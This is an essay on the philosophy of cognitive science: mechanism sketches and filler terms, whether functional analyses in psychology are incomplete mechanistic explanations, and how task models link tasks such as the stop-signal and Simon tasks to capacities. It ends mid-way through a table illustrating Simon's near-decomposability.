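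The "gate" of the sodium channel was once a filler term for whatever opened and closed the pore. Physiologists drew it as a blob with a dotted outline or put the word in quotation marks. They knew that it marked a gap in their knowledge, and they published many how-possibly accounts to fill it. Bertil Hille's textbook on ion channels illustrates twelve, including gates that swing, slide, twist, pinch the pore shut or plug it like a ball on a chain. The channel turned out to have two gates, one that opens when the cell is stimulated and another that stops the flow a few milliseconds later. The second gate is a loop of the channel's own protein, between the third and fourth of its four domains. Once physiologists knew this, they could predict what would happen if they altered the loop, so "gate" was no longer a filler term.

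A rough test for a filler term is to replace it with "does whatever is needed here". If the account's predictions don't change, the term was marking a gap in the account.

### How biologists filled a gap in protein synthesis

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are twenty standard kinds of amino acid, and their order differs from protein to protein. In the early 1950s some biologists suspected that the order of the four bases in DNA determined the order of the amino acids. Watson's sketch began with DNA in the cell's nucleus and ended with a protein outside the nucleus, in the cytoplasm. Something therefore had to carry the pattern of bases out of the nucleus, and Watson proposed that RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA, did this. The sketch still had a gap, because it did not explain how a pattern of bases could put amino acids in order.

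*Crick's Adaptor Hypothesis and the Discovery of Transfer RNA* (Fry, 2022) reports that the physicist George Gamow proposed that amino acids fit into diamond-shaped cavities between the bases of DNA and join up there into a chain. He counted exactly twenty shapes of cavity, one for each amino acid. Francis Crick came to doubt that amino acids would fit such cavities. In a paper that he circulated in early 1955 but never published, he proposed that each kind of amino acid has an adaptor. A special enzyme attaches the amino acid to its adaptor, the adaptor binds to a complementary stretch of bases, and the amino acid then joins the growing chain.

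Crick had not found an adaptor, but he had specified that the molecule filling this gap had to carry one particular amino acid and recognise particular bases. RNA was a good candidate because its own bases can pair with others. Stegmann (2016), in *'Genetic Coding' Reconsidered*, concludes from published and unpublished papers of the 1950s that talk of a genetic "code" referred to mechanism sketches of this sort, which gave how-possibly explanations of the order of amino acids.

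Meanwhile, the Harvard biochemists Mahlon Hoagland and Paul Zamecnik were working backward from the finished protein. In Darden's reconstruction, they started from the strong covalent bonds that hold a protein's amino acids together, which take energy to form. Biochemists had a schema for such reactions, in which the starting materials first use energy to form a high-energy intermediate, which then turns into the product. Each amino acid should therefore have a high-energy form just before it joins the chain. Hoagland and Zamecnik isolated this intermediate and were surprised to find RNA associated with it. The schema had no role for RNA, which is neither a starting material nor a product of the reaction. This RNA, now called transfer RNA, was Crick's adaptor.

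Darden and Craver, in *Strategies in the interfield discovery of the mechanism of protein synthesis*, call the two directions of reasoning forward chaining and backtracking. Molecular biologists started from DNA and asked what its bases could do next. Biochemists started from the protein and asked what must have come just before it, and the two lines of reasoning met at the RNAs.

It is less clear how much any sketch guided the search. Hoagland and Zamecnik did not know about Crick's hypothesis when they did their experiments. Fry finds that most researchers ignored or distrusted the hypothesis until the experiments convinced them. He also says that no theory guided those experiments. This seems too strong if Hoagland and Zamecnik were looking for a high-energy intermediate, but that expectation did not lead them to look for RNA. Darden herself presents these strategies in hindsight, as methods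 that scientists could have used whether or not they did. Because Crick described transfer RNA before he knew that anyone had found it, the case is good evidence that the constraints in a sketch can pick out the right part, but weaker evidence that biologists usually find parts this way.

Researchers had more trouble with a neighbouring gap because they thought they had filled it. Messenger RNA carries the pattern from DNA, but through the 1950s the dominant theory was that RNA in the ribosomes, the structures where cells assemble proteins, carried it. Fry notes that researchers didn't search for messenger RNA because none of them had envisaged it.

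### The argument that functional analyses are sketches

Biologists did not regard the account of protein synthesis as finished until they had identified the molecules. Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, argue that psychologists should regard their own analyses in the same way. They oppose the traditional view, due mainly to Fodor and Cummins, that functional analysis is a separate kind of explanation and can be complete without any account of the parts. Their argument runs as follows:

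1. Psychologists explain capacities by functional analysis.
2. A functional analysis is a mechanism sketch, which omits some of the mechanism's structure.
3. A mechanism sketch is an incomplete mechanistic explanation.
4. So psychological explanations are mechanistic explanations, though incomplete ones.

Both sides generally accept the first premise, and the third is true by definition. Nearly all the dispute is about the second, which Piccinini and Craver defend separately for three forms of functional analysis.

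- **Task analysis** splits a capacity into simpler capacities without mentioning components. For example, the capacity to follow a recipe includes the capacities to read and to recognise ingredients. Piccinini and Craver argue that if a simpler capacity really helps to explain the whole one, some component or arrangement of components must have it. Otherwise the split is arbitrary.
- **Analysis by internal states** cites states that it identifies by what they do, such as beliefs and desires. Piccinini and Craver argue that these must be states of the system's components. Beliefs and desires might occupy separate memory stores, for instance, or share one store and carry different tags.
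- **Box diagrams**, or "boxology", divide the system into components and identify each by its job, with arrows for the flow of information. Several diagrams may predict the same behaviour. Piccinini and Craver argue that we get a better description of the system by requiring the boxes to correspond to real components.

The reasoning is much the same in each case. Many analyses may fit a system's behaviour equally well. If one explains the behaviour and the others merely predict it, something must make that one correct, and Piccinini and Craver think only the system's actual components can. An analysis therefore explains the behaviour only if it implies that such components exist, which makes it a mechanism sketch.

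Bantegnie, in *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question*, would restrict the argument to box diagrams. A task analysis can attribute the simpler capacities to the whole person, like the cook who does all his own stirring, whereas a mechanistic explanation attributes them to parts. Beliefs and desires explain why someone waved at a friend, not why she has a capacity. Bantegnie regards these exclusions as mild amendments because psychologists can use box diagrams to explain both simple and complex capacities.

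### Explaining without the parts

Weiskopf, in *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, rejects the second premise. He admits that most models in psychology are sketchy at present, but points out that psychologists can improve them in two ways. They can say more precisely what each component does, or they can go down a level and explain how the brain implements it. Removing filler terms may require only more precision at the same level.

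His main example is Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, the system that holds information for a short time while a person uses it. One component, the phonological loop, consists of a short-term store and a rehearsal process that refreshes its contents. Experiments have shown a good deal about what the store holds, so "store" is more than a filler term. People find it harder to recall "man, cat, map, cab, can" than "pit, day, cow, sup, pen", because the words in the first list sound alike. Similarity of meaning has no such effect, so the store seems to hold words by their sound. If people keep repeating an irrelevant word while they read a list, similar-sounding words are no longer harder to recall than others. The model explains this because the repetition occupies the process that turns written words into sounds. Psychologists learned all this without knowing how neurons implement the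 store.

The philosopher David Barrett also defends the traditional view. He accepts that each operation requires some part, but denies that a functional analysis has to include any details about it. He thinks psychologists can often choose between rival analyses by their incidental effects and their simplicity. Similarly, when Piccinini posted a summary of *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a reader brought up Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's analysis of how people solve arithmetic puzzles in which letters stand for digits. It predicted people's behaviour with about 90% accuracy, which the reader thought would be a striking accident if the analysis explained nothing.

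Piccinini and Craver reply that accurate prediction is not explanation, and that we need details of the mechanism to tell correct analyses from incorrect ones. Weiskopf answers, correctly, that evidence for a psychological model can come from anywhere, including the brain, but that how we confirm an explanation is a different question from what it must contain. A fingerprint may show that Willie Sutton robbed a bank, for example, but it doesn't help to explain why. The mechanists' reply has more force when two analyses predict the same behaviour, as some serial and parallel models of memory search do. A psychologist who chooses one of these models without further evidence has only a how-possibly account.

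Piccinini and Craver also protect their claim by allowing that a part may be so spread out in the brain that nobody can describe it neatly. Weiskopf objects that it is then hard to think of a complex system that would not count as a mechanism, and that calling psychology mechanistic then conveys little.

An analysis may also leave out the parts to be more general. The same analysis of selling a drink can apply to the vending machine and to a stallholder with a cash tin, but a version that mentioned the coil would not apply to the stallholder. Barberis (2013), in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, argues that this creates a dilemma for mechanists. If they value generality, they have no reason to call such an analysis unsatisfactory. If they do not, functional analysts have different aims, and functional analysis is not a kind of mechanistic explanation.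 A mechanist could reply that an analysis that omits the parts on purpose is a schema, but this concedes much of the objection, since a schema is not deficient in the way a sketch is.

Lawrence Shapiro argues that some questions can be answered by describing only an operation. His example is Sternberg's memory-scanning experiment, where Rumana interprets the question as contrastive: why did people take as long to answer when the test digit was on the list as when it wasn't? Sternberg answered that they check every digit before responding, and it is hard to see what a description of neurons would add. Even if Sternberg was wrong and people compare all the digits at once, the correct answer would still be about an operation. Mechanists can reply that they want to explain the whole phenomenon, not just one contrast. Rumana accepts this reply but thinks they should still concede the contrastive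 cases.

### What psychologists mean and what they do

Bantegnie objects instead to how Piccinini and Craver defend the premise that functional analyses are sketches. The premise is about what psychologists actually produce, but Piccinini and Craver argue for it by claiming that analyses without components would be bad explanations. At most, this shows that psychologists ought to produce only sketches. Bantegnie thinks Piccinini and Craver's critics make the same mistake in reverse when they argue that functional analyses are good explanations.

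On Bantegnie's reading, whether a box diagram is a mechanism sketch depends on what the psychologist intends. If she uses the word "store" to refer to some neural structure, even if she couldn't identify it, her diagram is a sketch. Piccinini and Craver are then making the radical claim, on this reading, that all psychologists who explain cognitive capacities have this intention, so there are no functional analyses in the traditional sense.

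Mechanists could reply that their claim is about analyses that succeed as explanations, not about what psychologists intend. This is a natural way to read them, but Bantegnie points out that it would limit their conclusion to psychology that succeeds in explaining something. It would leave open whether psychology as people practise it is distinct from neuroscience.

Catherine Stinson argues that if psychologists' models were sketches of neural mechanisms, one would expect researchers to fill them in gradually, as physiologists did with the sodium channel. She compared the channel's gate with the "filter" in models of attention. In 1958 Donald Broadbent proposed the filter to explain how people who hear a different message in each ear can follow one and ignore the other. But people often notice their own name in the message they are ignoring, and in 1960 Anne Treisman changed the filter so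 that it weakened the other messages instead of blocking them. In 1977 Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider added a second pathway for tasks that require deliberate control. Neither change addressed what the filter was made of, and researchers didn't try to match the model's parts to brain regions until decades after Broadbent's proposal. Meanwhile, thousands of papers in other areas of psychology relied on the model as an explanation of attention.

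Bantegnie replies that a psychologist can intend to refer to neural structures without using a neural term, so Stinson's history does not refute the claim about intentions. Broadbent is an awkward case for both sides. He hoped physiologists would eventually connect his model to their findings, which suggests he saw it as unfinished. But he also compared the psychologist to a driver, who for many purposes does not need to know how the engine works. The history does show that researchers can improve an analysis for a long time, and use it widely, without identifying the parts. Whether the analysis was complete depends on standards of explanation, which history can't settle.

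### Whether the task belongs to the mechanism

In a draft of October 2025, Rumana tries to find the version of Piccinini and Craver's argument that survives these objections. She concedes that an analysis of a general type of behaviour may leave out the parts, because different systems may perform the same operations with different parts. She also concedes Shapiro's contrastive questions. This leaves full explanations of single behaviours, such as everything that made a difference when one student pulled a lever on one trial. Generality is no advantage here, and the parts made a difference just as the operations did. Her version has two premises:

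1. Full functional analyses and full mechanistic explanations of a single behaviour both represent its dependence on events that involve parts of the organism.
2. If two explanations represent the same kind of dependence, they belong to the same kind of explanation.

It follows that the two are the same kind of explanation. Piccinini and Craver seem to hold a stronger second premise, with "if and only if" in place of "if", but Rumana points out that the conclusion follows without it. Her weaker version also allows people to classify explanations in other ways, such as by the mathematics they use.

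She then raises an objection of her own. Functional analyses in psychology usually explain how people manage to respond correctly, and what makes a response correct may lie outside the person. In Sternberg's experiment, marks form digits, and the digits stand for numbers. Whether the test number is on the list determines which lever gives the true answer, and the instructions make pulling that lever correct. Rumana calls this structure the task.

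Each step in the task has a counterpart in the student, who takes in the marks, represents the numbers, checks the list, reaches a verdict and pulls a lever. But not every step in the student has a counterpart in the task. The student makes separate comparisons, while the task depends only on whether the number is on the list. On Rumana's account, a functional analysis explains a correct response by showing how the steps in the person correspond to those in the task. By contrast, an explanation of the arm movement need not mention correctness.

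Suppose a student mishears the instructions and swaps the levers. The process that takes her from seeing the test digit to pulling a lever might be the same as in a student whose instructions did assign the levers that way, but her answers would be wrong and the other student's would be right. In that case, correctness depends on something besides the process that produces the response, and the first premise is false, because a functional analysis also represents a relation between the person and the task.

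Rumana does not claim to have proved that tasks are independent of mechanisms. If a task is just what a mechanism does, or what natural selection favoured it for doing, the argument for sketches still holds. A critic could also deny that matching a task is a kind of dependence. Rumana replies that a response must match the task to be correct, even though the match does not produce the response.

Her account may also contain a filler term, "register." She says that steps in the person register steps in the task, but psychologists rarely explain what this involves. In a companion paper on how mechanisms fit their tasks, Rumana proposes that a mechanism is appropriate to a task when its properties satisfy all the task's constraints. One of her cases is edge detection in the retina. Her proposal is similar to requiring the vending machine's store to have at least 13 states. It makes "registering"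 less mysterious, though the constraints still have to be worked out for each task.

If tasks are independent, the two sides may partly be explaining different things. Neuroscientists could in principle explain every movement of the student's arm and still need to check the instructions to find out whether she was right.

### What the dispute changes in practice

Neither side thinks psychologists should ignore the brain. Weiskopf accepts neural evidence for psychological models. Barberis notes that Piccinini and Craver accept that psychologists may choose their own phenomena, concepts and experiments. Both sides also want to replace filler terms.

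Boone and Piccinini disagree with Weiskopf about when an explanation is complete. In *The cognitive neuroscience revolution* (2015), Boone and Piccinini want explanations of cognition to be "mechanistic through and through", with computations and neural structures integrated at several levels. They would consider a precise model of working memory incomplete without an account of its implementation. On Weiskopf's view, the same model may already be a complete explanation of how people remember short lists, and how the brain implements it is a separate question. Their positions are now somewhat closer, since a later statement of Piccinini's position, *Composition, Realization, and Constitutive Explanation*, says that mechanistic explanations have the greatest depth compared with "functional" and other kinds. That is easier to accept than the claim that an analysis without components explains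 nothing.

The dispute also affects what researchers do when a box in a model has no matching region in the brain. Those who see the model as a sketch have a reason to revise it. But Weiskopf (2020), in *Integrative modeling and the role of neural constraints*, cites evidence that cognitive systems map onto overlapping, distributed networks, and argues that a psychological model and a neural model may describe different but equally real structures. If so, a box will often have no single matching region, and the lack of one is only weak evidence against the model. If the box is a store, much stronger evidence against it would be that nothing anywhere in the brain could be found that changed when the store's supposed contents changed.

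## Linking tasks to capacities without arguing in a circle

Researchers can't observe a capacity directly. To find out how well people remember, or which parts of the brain they use to remember, a psychologist has to set them a task and infer the capacity from their responses. The inference depends on what Francken and colleagues call a task model, a set of assumptions about how the stimuli and instructions engage the capacity and how the capacity then affects the response. (A task here is an experimental set-up, whereas Rumana uses the word for the structure that makes a response correct.) Everyone who took Clever Hans's taps as a measure of arithmetic was relying on a mistaken task model.

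Researchers can check a task model by comparing the task with other tasks or by looking at the brain. Both checks require assumptions about which tasks measure which capacities.

### The stop-signal task

Response inhibition is the ability to hold back an action that is no longer appropriate. *The Stop-Signal Paradigm* (Matzke, Verbruggen and Logan, 2018) gives the example of stopping yourself from crossing the street when a car comes round the corner. "Inhibit" is one of Craver's filler terms, and the stop-signal task is a well-known attempt to tie it to a measurement.

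*A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard procedure. A person sees an arrow and presses the matching left or right key as quickly as possible. On a quarter of the trials, a pair of crosses replaces the arrow after a short delay, and the person should then press nothing. The computer usually lengthens this delay by 50 ms after each successful stop and shortens it by 50 ms after each failure, so that people fail to stop about half the time.

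A successful stop produces no response that researchers can time, so they have to calculate how long stopping takes. They use a race model that Gordon Logan and William Cowan published in 1984, in which the arrow starts a "go" process and the crosses start a "stop" process. Whether the person presses the key depends on which process finishes first.

Suppose she presses the key on 45% of the stop trials. Then the stop process must finish at about the moment when the fastest 45% of go processes have finished. If she also did 200 ordinary go trials, this moment is the time of her 90th fastest response (0.45 × 200 = 90). Subtracting the average delay before the crosses from that time gives the stop-signal reaction time.

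In a simplified example, her 200 go responses take 401, 402, 403 ms and so on up to 600 ms, and the crosses always appear after 290 ms. Her 90th fastest response takes 490 ms, so her stop-signal reaction time is 490 − 290 = 200 ms.

This calculation assumes that every stop signal starts the stop process. If her attention wanders and she misses some signals, she will press the key more often, and the extra presses will make her estimated stopping time too long. The table shows the results for the same imaginary person, whose stop process still takes 200 ms whenever it starts.

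| Stop signals she misses | Stop trials on which she presses | Go response at that rank | Estimated stop-signal reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 490 ms | 200 ms |
| 10% | 50.5% | 501 ms | 211 ms |
| 20% | 56% | 512 ms | 222 ms |

An investigator who compared her with a more attentive person would conclude that she was worse at inhibiting responses. Presenting some stop signals at the same time as the arrow can reveal the problem, because almost everyone who notices the signal on those trials should be able to stop.

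The model also assumes that the go process runs in the same way whether or not a stop signal follows. To check this, Verbruggen and colleagues recommend comparing response times. The responses people fail to stop should be the fast ones, so on average they should be faster than responses on go trials. *Design issues and solutions for stop-signal data* reports that in a large American study of child development, responses averaged 456 ms on failed stops and 543 ms on go trials, as the model predicts. But 524 of the 8,464 children were slower on failed stops than on go trials, and the check detects only severe violations of the assumption.

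Researchers disagree about how often the assumption fails. *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks* (2021) found that it failed systematically when the stop signal came soon after the go stimulus. *Proactively Adjusting Stopping* ran four checks and found no violation, perhaps because matching a key to an arrow is so easy. *The Difficulty in Numerical Computation Impacts Motor Decisions in a Stop-Signal Task* (2026), in which people compared numbers, gives some support to this explanation. When the comparison was easy, failed stops were on average 62 ms faster than go responses, but when it was hard the gap was only 21 ms. The kind of action matters too. In *Comparing anticipatory and stop-signal response inhibition*, all the participants passed the check on the standard task, but only 20% of them passed when they had to time their response to a moving indicator.

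Even a correct estimate might not measure inhibition, since the stop-signal reaction time covers everything from seeing the crosses to cancelling the movement. In *Non-decision time*, Statham, Schmid and colleagues (2026) reanalysed seven datasets and ran a new experiment. They argue that the measure depends largely on how long visual signals take to reach the brain and how long movements take to carry out, rather than on any process of control. If they are right, someone with good self-control may still have a slow stop-signal reaction time because visual signals take longer to reach their brain.

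### The Simon task

Psychologists also use the Simon task to measure response inhibition. People might have to press the left key for a green light and the right key for a red one, wherever the light appears. They respond more slowly when a green light appears on the right, and the average slowdown is called the Simon effect. According to the usual task model, people automatically start to prepare a response on the side where the light appears, and then have to interrupt it. But one could equally describe them as choosing between two responses, which takes longer when the evidence conflicts and need not involve any inhibition.

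If the two tasks measure one ability, people who stop quickly should tend to show small Simon effects. They should also tend to show small effects in two other tasks from the same family, the Stroop task and the flanker task. In the flanker task, people respond to a central item and ignore the items beside it. A 2026 review, *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks*, notes that researchers usually assume high correlations between such tasks but often fail to find them.

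In *Individual Differences in Inhibitory Control*, stop-signal reaction times correlated at 0.26 with response times in the Stroop task and 0.29 with those in the flanker task. A correlation of 0.29 means one measure accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. Even that figure may overstate what the tasks share, because someone with generally quick reactions will do well on both.

*Strategy and Processing Speed Eclipse Individual Differences in Control Ability* used a mathematical model to separate conflict from general speed in seven datasets covering the Simon, flanker and Stroop tasks. Across tasks, the conflict measures correlated at less than 0.05, but people's speed and strategy were consistently related from one task to another. The conflict measures did not correlate even between two versions of the Simon task that differed in how the experimenters arranged the trials.

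One explanation is that the measurements are poor. The Simon effect is a difference between two averages, and errors in both averages affect it. Kucina, Wells and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, discuss why tasks with very dependable group effects can be bad at ranking individuals. If nearly everyone slows down by about 40 ms, every experiment will find the effect, but the small differences between people will be mostly noise. The standard formula is

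observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

where reliability runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measurement. With reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, two tasks that measured exactly the same ability would correlate at only about 0.49.

Poor measurement probably isn't the only reason a single ability has been so hard to find. Rey-Mermet, Singmann and Oberauer conclude in a 2025 paper, featured in the Psychonomic Society's *How attentional control got too much attention*, that neither measurement error nor trade-offs between speed and accuracy explain the difficulty. Others hope to do better with new tests. In *Nature and Measurement of Attention Control*, Burgoyne, Tsukahara and colleagues (2023) introduced versions of the Stroop, flanker and Simon tasks that take less than three minutes each and that they report are reliable.

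The choice of measure can also change the answer. *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents* found that response times on the two tasks were unrelated, but that adolescents who were slower to stop made more errors on the Stroop task. *Inhibitory Control, Shifting, and Working Memory Updating Domains form Cognitive Phenotypes*, a 2026 study of monkeys, also found a low average correlation, 0.02, among several measures of resistance to interference.

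Correlations can't settle whether two tasks engage the same capacity, though better data would help. Scores on two tasks that require the same operation might not correlate if people hardly differ in how well they perform it. Scores might also correlate only because both tasks require pressing a button quickly. Telling these cases apart requires a task model for each task.

### Three connected problems

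Francken and colleagues call this the operationalization problem. Researchers have to justify the claim that a given task elicits a given capacity, but they rarely have evidence of the capacity except from such tasks. In the 1920s the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed, in effect, to define a concept by the procedure for measuring it. On the strictest version of this view, the stop-signal and Simon tasks can't measure the same capacity because they are different procedures, and neither can measure the capacity that keeps a pedestrian from stepping into the road.

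Most researchers want to say more than that, so they look for independent evidence in the brain. If two tasks engage the same mechanism, they presumably elicit the same capacity. But it is easy to assume the answer before looking. *Frontal and Parietal Activities Associated With Different Inhibitory Processes* (2025) reports an experiment that recorded people's brain activity during a task combining stop signals with a version of the Stroop task. The experimenters took the familiar pattern of response times and errors as confirmation that the task elicited the usual inhibitory processes, so they considered it suitable for studying how the brain responds to demands for inhibition. This is normal practice, but it means the recordings can't serve as independent evidence that the task elicits inhibition.

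If researchers avoid this mistake and simply ask whether two tasks engage the same mechanism, they face the abstraction problem, which is to decide when two mechanisms are of one kind. Francken and colleagues illustrate it with magnets, an example from Dennett. Lodestones, ceramic magnets and electromagnets all attract iron, so their behaviour makes them one kind. But they are three kinds if we classify them by how they become magnetic. Lightning may have magnetised the lodestone, a manufacturer presses heated powder in a magnetic field to make the ceramic magnet, and an electromagnet needs a current in a coil. They are one kind again if we describe their insides more abstractly, since in all of them many tiny magnetic effects add up in one direction.

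Which differences between mechanisms we may ignore depends on what we want the mechanism to explain. Someone who wants a magnet that switches off has a reason to put electromagnets in a separate class, while someone who only wants to pick up pins does not. Looking more closely at the magnets won't reveal which level of description is right. Calling two neural mechanisms the same also always means ignoring some differences, because no two brains are alike cell for cell.

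The boundary problem is to decide what belongs to a mechanism and what is only background. An electromagnet attracts nothing without its power source. Is the power source part of the magnet, or a condition for its working? Room temperature also affects a magnet's strength, but few people would count the room as a part.

Stopping raises the same question. If the capacity is to refrain from pressing a key when crosses appear, the route from the eye to the brain is part of the mechanism. If it is to cancel an action one has already begun to prepare, that route is background, and Statham and colleagues' result would mean that the stop-signal reaction time mostly measures the background. In practice, neuroscientists draw the boundary with a control task. Comparing stop trials with rest would keep all the activity involved in seeing a signal, while comparing them with trials on which a signal appears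 but requires no stopping would remove much of it. Researchers already need an opinion about what the stop-signal task measures to choose between these controls.

The three problems therefore form a circle:

1. To find out whether two tasks elicit the same capacity, we ask whether they engage the same mechanism.
2. To find out whether they engage the same mechanism, we have to decide which differences matter and which parts belong to it.
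3. To decide these things, we have to know which capacity the mechanism is supposed to explain.
4. To characterise the capacity, we rely on tasks, and we need to know which tasks elicit it.

### Whether the circle is vicious

Francken and colleagues argue that the circle is not vicious, because researchers may come back with different tasks and a narrower question than the one they started with. Their example is how people use expectations to make out a picture in visual noise. One set of experiments suggested that the brain suppresses expected information, and another study suggested that the brain strengthens it. Described abstractly, both mechanisms use predictions to improve perception, so it was unclear whether to count them as one kind or two. In 2012 Peter Kok and colleagues ran a new experiment in which sounds led people to expect particular striped patterns. The results favoured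 strengthening, at least for the time being.

A new task is not enough by itself, because each task needs its own task model and all the models may share a mistake. In *The Legend of Hermann the Cognitive Neuroscientist*, Gessell (2021) imagines a researcher, Hermann, who believes in the mental faculties Kant described. Hermann scans people's brains while they do tasks that require Kant's various forms of judgement. Each form goes with patterns of activity that are regular across people and studies, and he publishes the first map of the Kantian cortex. Any two different tasks will probably produce different activity somewhere in the brain, so Hermann could keep adding tasks and refining his map indefinitely.

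A circle could avoid being vicious if some result along the way can contradict its assumptions. The race model meets this condition. Researchers assume it when they calculate stop-signal reaction times, but it also predicts that failed stops will be faster than go responses, and for 524 children they weren't. Researchers could find this out without settling what response inhibition is or where in the brain it happens. However, the failure does not show which assumption is wrong, and the children who passed the check may still have been using some capacity other than the one psychologists have in mind. So the circle seems harmless in some research programmes and not in others, depending on whether their task models make predictions that can fail.

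### Temperature as a model of progress

Francken and colleagues compare the process to the development of temperature measurement, whose history the philosopher Hasok Chang told in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). In what Chang calls epistemic iteration, investigators start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

The first standard for temperature was the feeling of hot and cold. It was good enough to show that the liquid in a glass tube generally rises as things get hotter, which gave people a reason to trust the tube. They could then use the tube to correct the feeling. If you keep one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermometer gives a single reading.

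A circle much like the one Francken and colleagues describe appeared when people wanted to number the degrees on thermometers. Equal steps on a mercury thermometer correspond to equal steps in temperature only if mercury expands evenly, and testing that requires a thermometer that is already accurate. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without an accurate one, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other when he varied something that should make no difference. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers still agreed closely when he changed the density of the air, so he preferred them. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat to define temperature without relying on any particular substance, and physicists could work out how far the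 air thermometers had been wrong.

Francken and colleagues propose to judge progress by coherence, predictive adequacy and stability. Hermann's map is coherent and stable across people and studies, so prediction has to be the main test. The predictions must also concern results that nobody used to draw up the categories. Regnault's test was informative because the air thermometers could have disagreed. A second sign of progress is that the new standard explains where the old one worked and where it failed. Once people understood that a hand responds partly to how its own temperature is changing, they could see why touch is usually a fair guide and why it fails with the bowls. If researchers only redefine a capacity after each awkward result, so that the result no longer counts against it, they have neither predicted new results nor explained the old standard's successes and failures.

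By Regnault's standard, the Simon effect resembles the mercury thermometer. Two versions of the task should have identified the same people as good at resolving conflict, but they did not. The comparison is imperfect, because changing the thermometer doesn't change a bath of hot water, whereas changing the order of the trials may change how people do the task. *Strategy and Processing Speed* itself raises this possibility. If so, researchers need to explain which changes matter, and that explanation would be part of a better task model.

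Statham and colleagues' result looks more like progress. If delays in seeing and moving make up much of the stop-signal reaction time, that might explain its weak correlations with response times on so many other tasks, which involve similar delays. This explanation could fail a test, because if it is right, the correlations should shrink once researchers allow for the delays.

### Fixing the vocabulary or starting from the tasks

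Another response is to standardise the terms. The Cognitive Atlas and Neurosynth are databases that collect brain-imaging results and index them by the capacity each study was supposed to measure. Researchers can search hundreds of studies for the activity most strongly associated with "memory" or "attention". A shared vocabulary makes it harder for two laboratories to use one word for different things without noticing. But Burnston, in *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, points out that these projects take the existing categories for granted. If half the studies under "response inhibition" used stop signals and half used the Simon task, the combined map would show the activity associated with the label, whether or not both tasks measured the same capacity. The maps for different capacities do overlap, and the databases give no specific guidance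 on how to revise the categories when this happens.

Burnston concludes, more radically, that capacities such as memory and attention do not explain behaviour at all. He thinks that they are useful for suggesting which differences between tasks might affect how the brain processes information, and that researchers should focus on classifying tasks.

*How to build a cognitive ontology* turns this idea into a five-step procedure. Researchers collect the tasks used to study a capacity. They group the tasks by criteria such as similar brain activity, shared history in the literature and experts' judgements of similarity. They weigh the groupings against each other, test the combined result in its intended use, and only then name the groups. In a hypothetical example, five tasks that psychologists use to study working memory end up in two groups, "maintenance" and "manipulation". Different purposes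 may justify different weights, so a clinic that wants to predict the course of Alzheimer's disease could arrive at a different list from a laboratory.

The advantage of using brain data as one criterion among several is that nobody has to find the uniquely correct boundaries of a mechanism. But the procedure probably still presupposes a list of capacities. The first step collects tasks from papers about "working memory", and experts who judge similarity will presumably use the concepts they learned as students. That would not matter if the fourth step could expose a bad grouping, but the proposal leaves how to carry out this evaluation to future research. Without it, Hermann could follow the other four steps with a panel of Kantians and never discover that their grouping was bad.

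The philosopher Beate Krickel argues that identifying cognitive capacities from neural mechanisms alone, without tasks, would give a trivial list. Kauffman's principle that every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon helps explain why. People can press a key only for green lights that appear on the left, for example, so some mechanism in them is responsible for this, and the same is true of any other performance. If having a mechanism were enough to qualify, every one of these performances would be a cognitive capacity. Krickel still gives mechanisms an important role, as indirect evidence about which set of categories would best organise our knowledge.

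With Mariel Goddu, she has also proposed a way to shorten the list. *Cognitive Ontology in Terms of Cognitive Homology* starts from the way biologists classify body parts. A bat's wing and a whale's flipper do different jobs but count as the same part, because both are versions of a forelimb inherited from a common ancestor. Doing the same job is not enough, so a dolphin's flipper and a shark's fin count as different parts. Krickel and Goddu would count two capacities as the same if the same kind of developmental mechanism, including learning as well as brain growth, produces them. This gives researchers a standard that does not come from performance on the tasks in question, but they would still have to decide when two developmental mechanisms are the same. Krickel and Goddu suggest looking for a step in development that nothing else can replace, and they present the idea as the start of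 a research programme.

Laboratory tasks can also distort the functions that neuroscientists assign to parts of the brain. Rathkopf (2013), in *Localization and Intrinsic Function*, calls a function attributed to an anatomical area task-bound if researchers can't describe it without mentioning a behavioural task from some type of experiment. By 1984 one specialist could list twenty theories of what the hippocampus does. Rats need it to remember where a platform is hidden under cloudy water, which suggests that it makes maps. Rats with damage to one part of it fail to freeze when in danger, which suggests that it inhibits behaviour. Each theory suits the type of experiment it came from. Rathkopf argues that the list of functions is unlimited because experimenters can always invent new tasks.

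He accepts that such functions can guide the search for a mechanism, but objects that they can't explain why an area has the structure it has. By contrast, the fatty sheath around many nerve fibres has one function, speeding up signals, which explains both why it insulates and why it has gaps. A more general description of the hippocampus, such as "predicting sequences", would cover many of the experiments. But some neuroscientists say the whole brain predicts sequences, so this description can't explain the unusual layers of the hippocampus in particular. This is the abstraction problem again, with the useful constraint that the description of an area's function should be general enough to apply across tasks, yet specific enough to distinguish that area from its neighbours.

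## Systems that resist the split, and research that starts from the parts

Functional analysis works best when a system has operations that investigators can study one at a time. Some philosophers and neuroscientists doubt that the brain is such a system. Others expect to find its operations by mapping the parts first, which reverses the usual order.

### Near-decomposability

Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its components are stronger than the interactions between them. His example was a building that loses no heat to the outside. Heat moves slowly through the walls between its rooms and quickly through the partitions that divide each room into cubicles.

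Suppose room A contains cubicles A1 and A2, and room B contains B1 and B2. Each figure in the table is an invented percentage for a pair of cubicles. Every minute, the temperature of each cubicle in the pair moves towards the other's by that percentage of the difference between them.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **A2** | 20 | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **B1** | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | 20 |
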